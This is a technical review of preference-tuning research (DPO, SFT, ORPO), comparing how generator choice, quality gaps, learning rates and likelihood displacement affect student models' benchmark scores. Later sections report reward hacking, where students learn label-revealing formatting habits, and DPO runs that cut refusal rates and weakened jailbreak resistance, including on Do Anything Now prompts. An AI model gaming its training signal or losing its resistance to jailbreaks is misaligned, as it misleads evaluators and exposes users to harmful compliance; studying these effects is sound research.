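If the chosen model uses bullet points 70% of the time and the rejected model 40%, guessing which response was chosen from bullet points alone is right 65% of the time. In the headings experiment, guessing from headings would have been right every time. More data doesn't help, because it contains the same difference. An overall average can also hide such differences. If the chosen model uses bullet points more often than the rejected model in mathematics and less often in other answers, the two differences may cancel across the dataset, but a student can still learn each of them separately.

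Preference tuning can't distinguish such a habit from a real improvement, so it moves the student toward both. Curci and colleagues show that drawing responses from a varied pool of models reduces the problem as long as the habit isn't linked to quality, because the habit then appears in the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected response in others.

### Does DPO simply change the model less?

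DPO used lower learning rates than supervised fine-tuning, by an amount that varied between experiments. The resulting smaller steps may be one reason DPO did no visible harm on UltraFeedback-Weak, and they could help explain other results too.

| Experiment | Learning rates tried for DPO | Learning rates tried for SFT |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback-Weak and bold headings | $10^{-7}$ to $7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
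| Student's own responses | $10^{-8}$ to $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Responses from six Qwen generators | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

With the six Qwen generators, every SFT learning rate was at least ten times every DPO learning rate. The gap was narrower for UltraFeedback-Weak, and the two ranges overlapped for the student's own responses. The rates are reasonably comparable between methods because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients so that step size depends mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the scale of the loss.

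Geng and colleagues also used different batch sizes, 32 pairs for DPO and 256 responses for SFT, so DPO made eight times as many updates in each pass over the data. In the headings experiment, DPO made 512 updates and SFT made 64 or 128. Multiplying the peak learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough limit on how far a single weight could move. This limit is between 0.00005 and 0.00036 for the DPO runs and between 0.00006 and 0.0064 for the SFT runs. Most of the SFT range is higher, but an SFT run with a low learning rate could have moved the weights less than a DPO run with a high one.

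The student models' behavior is more informative than how far their weights could move. DPO added 75 headings per response, while the largest change under SFT was 19, even though DPO used a lower learning rate than any of the SFT runs. So in that experiment, DPO clearly didn't leave the model close to where it started.

The controls support the same conclusion, though the equal pairs are weak evidence by themselves, because we would also see a count of 6.1 if DPO had barely changed the model. But the models trained on the three kinds of pair used the same range of settings and ended at 81.1, 6.1 and 1.1. Small updates alone would have left all three near 5.9, so the result depended on how the chosen and rejected responses differed.

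The evidence from benchmarks is less clear than the evidence from counting headings. When the student wrote its own chosen responses, swapped labels gave worse scores than correct ones, which step size can't explain. But the difference was only 1.1 points, not much more than its likely error.

The large gains are better evidence that the contrast itself helps, because small steps can explain why a student loses little but not why Tülu-3-8B-SFT improved so much on the Qwen pairs. Sun and colleagues' matched runs of SFT and ORPO also suggest that step size isn't the whole explanation. Their DPO runs on mathematics pairs used the same learning rate, $10^{-5}$, and still improved both students. But all of these runs trained small adapters, which usually need higher rates, so they don't show that DPO on all of a model's weights would be safe at that rate.

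Cai and colleagues compared SFT and DPO over full training, using a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for both. DPO with real faulty programs still outperformed DPO with gibberish, which did about as well as SFT for the three larger students. The steps were equally small in all of these runs, so the advantage must have come from the content of the rejected responses. But the chosen responses were correct programs from GPT-4o, so the experiment can't show what SFT on weak responses would do at that learning rate.

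Step size may therefore still partly explain the 8B student's large drop in scores under SFT on UltraFeedback-Weak. Running SFT on the same responses at DPO's learning rates, with the same batch size, would show how much of the drop came from larger steps. If SFT then did no harm, the contrast between responses would still be needed to explain the gains on other datasets, but not to explain why DPO did no harm on this one.

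## How large must the gap be, and does the preferred response's quality still matter?

Geng and colleagues found that a student learns more from a larger quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses only up to a modest gap, and that the chosen response needs to be only about as good as the student's own. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude instead in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the chosen response's quality matters far more than the gap. Both groups trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO, so the choice of student can't explain the disagreement.

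### Twenty-one pairs of Qwen models

The seven Qwen 2.5 Instruct models (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters) form 21 pairs. Geng and colleagues built a preference dataset from each pair, using the size rule and 100,000 of the Tülu 3 prompts. They trained the student on each dataset, tried three learning rates and two values of $\beta$, and averaged its scores over their usual eleven benchmarks.

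GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5, as Lambert and colleagues had it do for Tülu 3. The gap between two models is the difference in their average scores. The student's results rose with the gap up to about 0.55 and then levelled off. That is a small gap, the same as if the chosen response scored one point higher in 55% of response pairs and equal in the rest.

The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, although its developers had made it very differently. Its gap and the gap for the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs are both past the point where results level off, which may partly explain why the two datasets worked about equally well.

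The levelling off may come from the weight $\sigma(-m)$ in the DPO gradient, which shrinks once the student has learned to tell two responses apart. A worse rejected response makes the pair easier to learn, but the student doesn't necessarily learn anything more useful from it.

The 0.55 figure is less precise than it looks, because all 21 gaps come from only seven average scores and so aren't independent. Narrow gaps also tend to occur between large models. Qwen 3B scored 3.98 out of 5, which leaves only about one point of the scale for the four larger models. So in most of the narrow-gap pairs, both responses probably came from models stronger than the student. Two of these datasets, in which the 72B model's responses were preferred over those of the 32B or 14B model, even lowered the student's scores, and the narrow gap may not be the only reason.

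*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a pool of 30 models. Drawing responses from only the 15 largest made DPO much less effective, while using only the 15 smallest worked reasonably well. A mix of the five largest and five smallest did about as well as the full pool. Large models may be too similar to give a useful contrast without smaller ones in the pool.

### How good must the chosen response be?

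Geng and colleagues also grouped the 21 datasets by the model that wrote the chosen responses, and took the best result from each group. The student improved in all six groups. It gained least from the 1.5B model's responses and much more from the 3B model's, which is about as strong as the student. Responses from even stronger models added little more.

Taking the best result favours the larger generators, because the 72B model wrote the chosen responses in six datasets and the 1.5B model in only one. The gains levelled off despite this, which makes the finding more convincing.

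The 1.5B model's dataset was also an outlier in the earlier comparison, where it helped less than expected for its gap. Geng and colleagues suggest that its chosen responses were too weak, since none of the other models that wrote chosen responses is much weaker than the student.

The rejected responses could also be the cause, but the weak chosen responses are more likely, because five other datasets also used the 0.5B model's responses as the rejected ones and none was an outlier. In the larger dataset built from the same two models, the 0.5B model's responses averaged 1,318 tokens and the 1.5B model's averaged 777. Geng and colleagues suspect that very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. GPT-4o would score such a response very low, which widens the gap, but a student that never repeats itself like this has little to learn from it.

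### The case for the chosen response

Pan and colleagues controlled the quality of individual responses instead of relying on the strength of the model that generated them. They collected five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. Most of the prompts came from UltraFeedback, and each result is an average of three training runs.

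In the first experiment, the rejected response was always the worst one, while the chosen response improved from low quality to the best available. On UltraFeedback, the student's average over five benchmarks rose from 59.8 to 64.3 as the chosen response improved, compared with 54.5 before training. When the chosen response was always the best one and the rejected response varied instead, the average stayed between 62.0 and 64.3.

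This comparison favours the chosen response, because improving it while the rejected one stays the same also widens the gap. Pan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that separates the chosen response's quality from the size of the gap. The table shows the change in the student's scores, in points. The reward model's scores are mostly negative, and higher is better.

| Change in the training data | What stayed the same | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
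|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen quality from −5.15 to −2.98 | Gap of about 3.5 | +8.7 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| Chosen quality from −6.59 to −3.56 | Gap of about 1.4 | +7.1 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.8 |
| Gap from 1.92 to 3.54 | Chosen responses | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Gap from 1.34 to 4.51 | Chosen responses | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

Over the range tested, raising the quality of the chosen responses improved every score, while widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses changed little. The gap's effect on AlpacaEval 2 is within the margin of error for a test with 805 questions.

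### What the theory assumes

Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They assume that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, and that training can adjust the probability of each response separately. If training continues until the DPO loss is as low as possible, the student's distribution becomes

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

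They conclude from this that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. The formula does imply this in one special case, where $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, because $\pi_r$ then cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the student matches $\pi_c$.

In general, though, the formula depends on the ratio between the two distributions, so the student can do better than both generators. Take a question with one right and one wrong response, which the student gets right 80% of the time. Suppose the chosen responses are right 70% of the time and the rejected ones 60%. The formula then gives a student that is right 86% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.7% at $\beta = 0.1$. If the chosen responses are right only 20% of the time and the rejected ones 10%, the student is right 90% of the time at $\beta = 1$. The second pair of generators is much worse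 but helps more, because the ratio between them is larger. Real training stops well before this limit, so these figures show only what the formula implies.

Pan and colleagues also argue that the data must contain good responses if the student is to learn to give them. They prove that a DPO step can't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves much the same result. Both proofs assume that each response's probability can change without affecting the others, which isn't true of a language model. When Kim and colleagues took a single DPO step on one pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. The bold-headings experiment is a more extreme case, since the student learned to write 81 headings from responses with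 at most three.

The chosen response's quality does become decisive when the current student writes the rejected responses during training. A model's own samples push it in no direction on average, so the rejected half of the DPO gradient largely disappears, leaving something close to SFT on the chosen responses plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. When Pan and colleagues tested this with the best UltraFeedback responses, SFT raised AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 35.8 and this form of DPO raised it to 37.6. The other four scores differed by less than a point between the two methods. With weak chosen responses, this kind of DPO should carry much the same risk as SFT.

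Kim and colleagues study the effect of better responses in a simplified model where each response is a single number, rewarded according to how close it is to the correct number. They assume that the true reward is known and that the better response is more likely to be labelled as chosen, following the Bradley–Terry model. They compare data in which both responses are ordinary samples from the student with data in which one of the two is the best of several samples.

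Their analysis predicts an advantage for the best-of-several version mainly when the student is far from the right answer. When the student is close to it, one of the two conditions for that advantage fails. Part of the argument also relies on an upper bound on the gradient's size, and the gradient itself may be smaller. Picking the best of several samples both improves the chosen response and widens the gap, so the analysis can't separate the two effects.

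They also tried the idea on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, replacing the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the student's own best samples, as picked by a reward model. The resulting model beat one trained on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round, it won 58.6%, but it had also received more training by then. These modest gains are consistent with Geng and colleagues' finding that better chosen responses add little once they reach the student's level.

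### Is the disagreement real?

The two groups largely agree about the gap. Pan and colleagues accept that DPO has nothing to learn from when the chosen and rejected responses are nearly the same, and they expect little benefit from making the rejected responses worse once the contrast is large enough. Geng and colleagues also found that the benefit levels off. A gap of 1.34 on the reward model's scale may already be past that point, although the reward model's scores can't be converted into GPT-4o's.

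*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compares DPO on 2,000 pairs of good responses with DPO on 2,000 pairs of bad ones, with no score gap within any pair. The good pairs gave AlpacaEval 2 scores of 2.7 for a Llama base model and 4.2 for a Mistral one, and the bad pairs gave 2.9 and 3.3. Those differences are within the test's error. Good responses apparently don't help much without a gap between them, though all four scores are so low that this test might not have detected a benefit.

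The two groups probably disagree about chosen quality mostly because they studied different ranges of it. Pan and colleagues took the responses for their second experiment from the original UltraFeedback data, much of which came from 2023 chatbots, so their low-quality chosen responses were probably worse than what the student could write. Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters in that range, as the 1.5B model's responses helped much less than the 3B model's. Scoring the student's own responses with the same reward model would test this explanation.

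The choice of benchmark also matters. When Pan and colleagues improved the chosen responses from high to best quality, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by another 5.6 points, but the other four scores rose by only 0.4 to 1.1. AlpacaEval 2 also accounts for almost half of the 4.1-point difference that Geng and colleagues found between the student trained on the 3B model's responses and the one trained on the 1.5B model's.

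GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the original Tülu 3 data higher than Qwen 3B's, but training on that data gave a slightly lower AlpacaEval 2 score, 32.8 against 36.1. Pan and colleagues selected their best responses with a reward model, which may share preferences with the judge that AlpacaEval 2 uses. If so, their students would gain more on that test than the quality of the responses alone would explain.

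Pan and colleagues also think it is unreasonable to expect a student to become much better than the chosen responses. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results, and different ranges can't explain the conflict. DPO on Qwen 3B's responses raised the student's IFEval score even though the student already scored higher than Qwen 3B.

### What does the gap consist of?

A single score can't show which differences the student learns from. Lee and colleagues looked for them in Nemotron-8B, their reasoning model. They used s1-3B for all the rejected traces and six increasingly capable models for the chosen ones, from s1-7B to Nemotron-49B. An LLM judge scored the traces from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

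- **Factuality:** whether the trace uses the values and conditions given in the problem
- **Strategy coherence:** whether the overall plan makes sense
- **Step coherence:** whether each step follows from the one before
- **Computational precision:** whether the arithmetic is right
- **Signal-to-noise:** how much of the trace is useful working

The gap widened on all five measures as the model generating the chosen responses improved, growing from 0.96 to 2.08 for step coherence. Scores in science and coding rose steadily, but scores in mathematics hardly changed, even though all the training problems were mathematical. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student was already so good at mathematics that it had little left to gain.

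Every step-coherence gap in this experiment was well above 0.55. Geng and colleagues used a different judge, but the flat mathematics scores are consistent with their curve. Their curve does not predict the gains in science and coding, so an average over many benchmarks may level off while some skills are still improving. Because the same generator produced all the rejected traces, a wider gap also meant better chosen traces, and these could have caused the gains rather than the wider gap.

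The most obvious difference between two mathematics traces is whether the final answer is correct. To test how much this matters, Lee and colleagues had one model, Nemotron-4B, write all the responses to 3,500 problems, then trained the student on each combination of correct and incorrect answers. Before training, the student averaged about 71.1 in mathematics.

All four combinations raised it, to between 71.9 and 73.0, even preferring incorrect answers over correct ones. Preferring correct answers over incorrect ones helped most, and preferring one incorrect answer over another helped least. On science questions, training on the two sets with incorrect rejected answers gave slightly higher scores (57.3 and 57.1) than training on the two with correct rejected answers (56.7 and 56.6).

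Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the learning comes from the quality of the reasoning, not from the final answer. That could explain why pairs with two correct or two incorrect answers helped. It is less likely to explain the gains from the reversed pairs, because a trace that ends in a wrong answer usually contains worse reasoning. Those gains may come from a general effect of DPO on mathematics traces, or from chance, since several of the tests are small. Training on the same pairs with random labels would help distinguish these explanations.

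Yao and colleagues also found that training a student model on pairs of wrong answers, with the one closer to the truth preferred, made some of its answers correct. They showed that such pairs are practical to label, since language models could identify the preferred answer up to 20.9% better than random guessing.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether some pairs are more useful for training than others. From 16,500 pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B traces, they selected those with the largest gap on each of the five qualities. Training on 5,000 selected pairs gave scores within 0.65 points of the full set's 60% on hard mathematics, and training on 1,000 raised the score by up to 2.3 points. Step coherence was the most reliable basis for selection.

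These results show that 5,000 pairs can be enough, but not that they must be the pairs with the largest gaps. A random 5,000 might have done nearly as well. Geng and colleagues found that subsets of their data, drawn without selecting for the gap, usually worked slightly better than all 264,806 pairs.

### How well does size predict quality?

The size rule creates a gap only if the larger model's response is usually better. Geng and colleagues report that the rule agrees with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and they compare this with an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. The comparison is loose because agreement depends on how different the two responses are. The rule should be less accurate for models closer in quality, such as Qwen 72B and 32B.

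If each wrong label cancels a right one, labels that are 80.5% accurate keep 61% of the signal. Yet replacing them with GPT-4o's own labels did not improve the average score. LLM judges tend to prefer longer responses, and the student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. Geng and colleagues think the extra length explains that student's lower AlpacaEval 2 score, since the benchmark corrects for length.

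Agreement with a judge doesn't prove that the labels are right, because the judge may favor the larger model's style. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the labels against known answers for seven pairs of generators. The larger model's responses were correct more often in every pair, by about 14 to 16 percentage points on search questions and 6 to 8 on reasoning problems.

But only 18 to 24% of the pairs had exactly one correct response. These figures imply that the size rule picked the correct one at least 79% of the time on search questions, which is close to its agreement with GPT-4o and well above the two thirds on mathematics pairs. In most of the remaining pairs, both answers were wrong. One response may still have contained better searches or reasoning, but checking final answers can't show whether the larger model wrote the better response.

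## When does preference tuning lower benchmark scores as well?

The size rule usually picks the better response, but training on pairs labelled this way doesn't always improve the student model. When Curci and colleagues trained seven small models on such pairs, most gained little and one lost three points. Training on judged data from many generators raised the average score of all seven. In other experiments, DPO has weakened refusals, broken output formats and disrupted the internal workings of one kind of model.

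### One pair of generators against many

One of the seven students was OLMo2-1B-SFT, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had made a preference dataset for it by collecting responses from many models and ranking them with an LLM judge. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts but generated new responses with five pairs of models, always treating the larger model's response as chosen. The table shows how each dataset changed the student's scores, in points.

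| Preference data | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judged data | +7.79 | +4.53 | +0.60 | +6.29 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.24 | +1.10 | −0.80 | +1.29 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +1.08 | +1.59 | −1.20 | +1.21 | +0.67 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.60 | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −1.32 | −0.37 | −1.40 | −0.45 | −0.88 |
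| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −1.08 | −0.37 | −1.60 | +0.91 | −0.53 |

The single pairs lowered the four-test average by 0.14 points overall, while the judged data raised it by 4.80. The standard error of that average is about 0.8 points, so none of the five single-pair results is clearly different from no change. The gap between them and the judged data is much too large to be chance.

The main experiments used the other six students, which had between 1.5B and 8B parameters. The table below shows their score changes, averaged over seven benchmarks. The last column is for data that Curci and colleagues later made with nine generators to test their explanation.

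| Student | Judged data | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | Average of five pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Aya-23-8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | – | – |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +1.14 | −2.99 | – | – |

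Every student scored higher with the judged data than with the Qwen3 pair. But 17 of the 20 runs behind the five-pair averages still raised the student's score, mostly by less than a point. Mistral gained slightly more from the Gemma pair (0.80 points) than from the judged data. The one large loss, for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, came mainly from two coding tests, where it lost 9.3 and 6.1 points. Both tests are small, so the overall loss is only a little more than twice its likely error.

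### Can length and style explain the difference?

Curci and colleagues attribute the lower scores to habits that reveal the label, such as one generator using bullet points more often than the other. A student can then reduce its loss by learning the habit, without becoming more capable.

Length is the easiest habit to measure. The chosen response was longer in 81 to 87% of pairs in the Qwen3 and Gemma data, compared with 55% in the judged data. It was longer in only 44 to 48% of pairs in the OLMo 2 data, yet those pairs didn't help OLMo2-1B-SFT any more than the other pairs did. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation, especially since all the runs used the length-normalised loss.

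To look for other habits, Curci and colleagues recorded eleven formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems, such as boxed results and bold text. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses by these features alone. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% for one OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair of models. Formatting alone can evidently be enough to separate chosen from rejected responses perfectly. They don't report the AUROC for the judged data, so it isn't clear how much less accurately formatting predicts the label there.

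During training, the students also learned to rank single-pair data about 27% more accurately than judged data. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the better ranking didn't bring better benchmark scores. Their argument assumes that the quality gap is the same in both datasets, but it may differ because different models wrote the responses. A wide gap also makes pairs easy to rank, and Geng and colleagues found that their student learned little more when the gap grew beyond a modest size.

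A direct test would remove the formatting differences and retrain the student, but Curci and colleagues considered this impractical because formatting habits vary between subjects. They instead used more generators, reasoning that a habit is a less reliable clue when many models write the chosen responses and many write the rejected ones. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and drew each chosen response from a higher tier than its rejected one. Three of the four students did better on this data than on data from the average single pair of models, but all four still did worse than on the judged data.

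The improvement is weak evidence for their explanation, because six of the nine generators were new. When Curci and colleagues mixed seven of the eight models from the earlier pairs and added no new ones, the students' averages were between 0.04 points lower and 0.39 points higher than with single pairs, a difference too small to measure reliably. Each of those seven models wrote only chosen or only rejected responses, so its habits still indicated the label. In the nine-model data, the three middle-tier models wrote both.

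Most of the improvement was on IFEval, one of the tests used to rank the nine generators. On the other six tests, two students did better with the nine-model data than with the average pair, and the other two did worse.

### Why did a single pair work for Geng and colleagues?

Geng and colleagues found that data made with a single pair of Qwen 2.5 models could replace the Tülu 3 preference data, and the same pair also worked for OLMo-2-7B-SFT. That student is the closest match to Curci and colleagues' OLMo2-1B-SFT because it comes from the same family and its judged data was made in a similar way. The gains below are averages over IFEval, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and a MATH test. Both groups used some form of each test.

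| | OLMo-2-7B-SFT | OLMo2-1B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pair generators | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Five pairs, from Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 |
| Gain from single-pair data | 6.1 | −0.1 |
| Gain from judged data | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Pairs per training step | 32 | 128 |
| Training steps | At least 3,000 | 1,000 |

On the same four kinds of test, the single pair gave the 7B student most of the gain from judged data but gave the 1B student none, so the choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the disagreement.

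The strength of the model that generates the rejected responses may matter. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 66.2 on GSM8K, below the 7B student's 73.5. But OLMo2-1B-Instruct scores 67.5 and Gemma 2 9B scores 79.5, both far above the 1B student's 51.9. Only the three pairs whose rejected responses came from these two models lowered the 1B student's average. DPO was therefore training that student away from answers that were often better than its own. This difference in strength can't explain everything, because Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct is about as weak as the 1B student on GSM8K and gained 1.32 points from the OLMo 2 32B and 1B pair.

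The learning rate also affects how much preference tuning lowers scores. Curci and colleagues found that a rate of $10^{-6}$ often did substantial damage with single-pair data, so they later tried rates as low as $10^{-8}$. At that rate 1,000 steps hardly change a model, so the best run from such a range will tend to show a score change near zero. Their first runs, including the one that lowered Qwen1.5-7B-Chat's score by three points, used no rate below $10^{-7}$. Geng and colleagues used rates from $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $5 \times 10^{-7}$, but with several times as many steps.

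The generators' habits may also have differed. In the Qwen 2.5 data, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so a student couldn't simply learn to write more. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the Qwen 2.5 pair would show whether the student or the data causes most of the difference.

### When judged data fails and training goes on too long

Olmo 3 Instruct was trained on both kinds of data. Its developers paired Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B under the size rule, and also had GPT-4.1 judge responses from a larger pool. The two kinds of data improved different benchmarks, and a mixture did better than either alone. So single-pair data can add something that judged data lacks, even if it is worse by itself.

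They had first built their preference data by updating an older recipe with a better judge and newer generators, but the resulting model did no better, and sometimes worse, than one trained on the older OLMo 2 data. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good, which left little contrast between chosen and rejected ones. They then included a weak model's response to every prompt and used the worst response as the rejected one, and the new data clearly beat the old. A varied pool of generators therefore isn't enough if all of them are strong.

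Both kinds of data also favoured long responses. The chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs made with the size rule. The developers dropped chat pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. This lowered the model's mathematics scores after DPO but led to better scores after reinforcement learning, where a limit on response length favoured concise answers.

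The amount of data also mattered. Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then leveled off or fell. AIME 2024 scores were still improving when the other two began to drop. A lower score after DPO can therefore mean that training went on too long for that skill, even if the pairs were good. Adding coding prompts also lowered coding scores.

### Likelihood displacement

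DPO can reduce its loss while making the chosen response less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). The lost probability goes to other responses, which is harmless if they are about as good as the chosen one but can be very harmful if they mean the opposite.

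The simplest experiments used a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and DPO trained the model to prefer one one-word answer over another. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes", which did no harm.

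The cause lies in how a model scores words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers $h$, and each token $z$ has its own list, or vector, $w_z$. The token's score is the inner product of the two. With the token vectors held fixed, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $w_c - w_r$, where $w_c$ and $w_r$ are the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. The score of every token then changes in proportion to

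$$\langle w_z,\; w_c - w_r \rangle$$

Suppose that "No" has the vector (1, 0.3), "Never" has (1.2, −0.3) and "Yes" has (−1, 0.3), where the first number represents negative meaning. The direction of training is the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which is (−0.2, 0.6). The subtraction cancels the negative meaning they share and slightly reverses it. One step of size 1 changes the score of "No" by −0.02, "Never" by −0.42 and "Yes" by +0.38. If "No" starts at 80% and the other two at 10% each, five steps leave "No" at 52% and "Yes" at 48%. The DPO loss falls throughout, because "No" keeps becoming more likely relative to "Never".

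Preference tuning cancels what the two responses have in common. This lets a student ignore a weak generator's habits, but it can also cancel strengths that both responses share and the student should keep.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

$H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the model's internal states $h$ over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, and a higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. Models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores ranging from the lowest set to the highest. Chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of characters that differ between the two responses didn't predict displacement.

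More training may not reverse the fall in the probability of chosen responses. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified loss, which pushes a response's probability back towards its original value when it falls, cut that share to 4.21%.

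Tülu-3-8B-SFT got worse when Geng and colleagues trained it on Qwen 72B's responses paired with those of the 32B or 14B model. Displacement may explain this, since the likelihoods of both responses fell during training. They suggest that this fall is especially harmful when both generators are much stronger than the student, because it teaches the student to avoid good answers. The small quality gap between such similar models may also have contributed. Running DPO again with an added SFT term, which keeps the chosen response likely, would help show how much of the decline comes from displacement.

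*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which DPO lowered scores in mathematics and reasoning. Displacement is a plausible cause, because few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so probability taken from a correct response can easily go to a wrong one. But DPO does not always lower these scores. It raised the mathematics scores of Tülu-3-8B-SFT and OLMo-2-7B-SFT by several points. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general training, since DPO has so often improved benchmark scores.

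### Effects on safety

Displacement made chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train them to refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model ranked refusals higher. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts.

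Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Most of the discarded pairs had two responses of the same kind, so in this case a small set of pairs with clearly different responses was much better than the full set.

Ordinary preference data can affect safety too. Geng and colleagues tested how often their student models refused unsafe requests and how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into complying. Higher scores are better in every column of the table.

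| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Average of eleven ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 90.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 61.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 63.4 |

Preference tuning hardly changed how often the student refused plainly unsafe requests, but it lowered resistance to jailbreaks with every dataset. Resistance fell most with the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, which had also raised scores on the ordinary benchmarks most. The student trained on those pairs dropped from 87.7 to 62.3 on the Do Anything Now set of jailbreaks.

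Geng and colleagues suggest that the higher-quality responses in this data come from the less safe model, since Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.6 for jailbreak resistance and the 1.5B model scores 71.1. That could explain why the loss was largest with this data, but not why it also occurred with the Llama data, where the larger model is more resistant (80.5 against 74.4). The prompts may be partly responsible, as all four datasets used nearly the same ones.

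In the table, jailbreak resistance falls as the benchmark average rises. This may be because a student that learns to follow instructions more closely also follows harmful ones more readily, but four datasets are too few to establish this. The tests included no students trained with SFT on the same responses, so they don't show whether SFT or preference tuning is safer.

### Broken output formats

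On tasks that require an exact format, a model can know the answer and still fail. When Sun and colleagues used DPO, the share of correctly formatted search sessions fell by 14 points, so they switched to ORPO. The fall was surprising because they had removed badly formatted sessions from the chosen responses but left them among the rejected ones, a contrast that should have taught correct formatting. ORPO's SFT term prevented the fall.

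An SFT term doesn't protect every format, however. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with length-normalised DPO plus an SFT term on 549 pairs about company filings. About two thirds of the pairs preferred long analytical answers over shortened ones with the figures removed, and the rest concerned which software tool to call. Averaged over eight random seeds, accuracy changed as follows:

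| Task | Change in accuracy, in points | Examples in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Copy three details from a passage | −0.55 | None |
| Write a tool call in a fixed format | −3.52 | 171 pairs |
| Answer with one of five labels | −30 | None |

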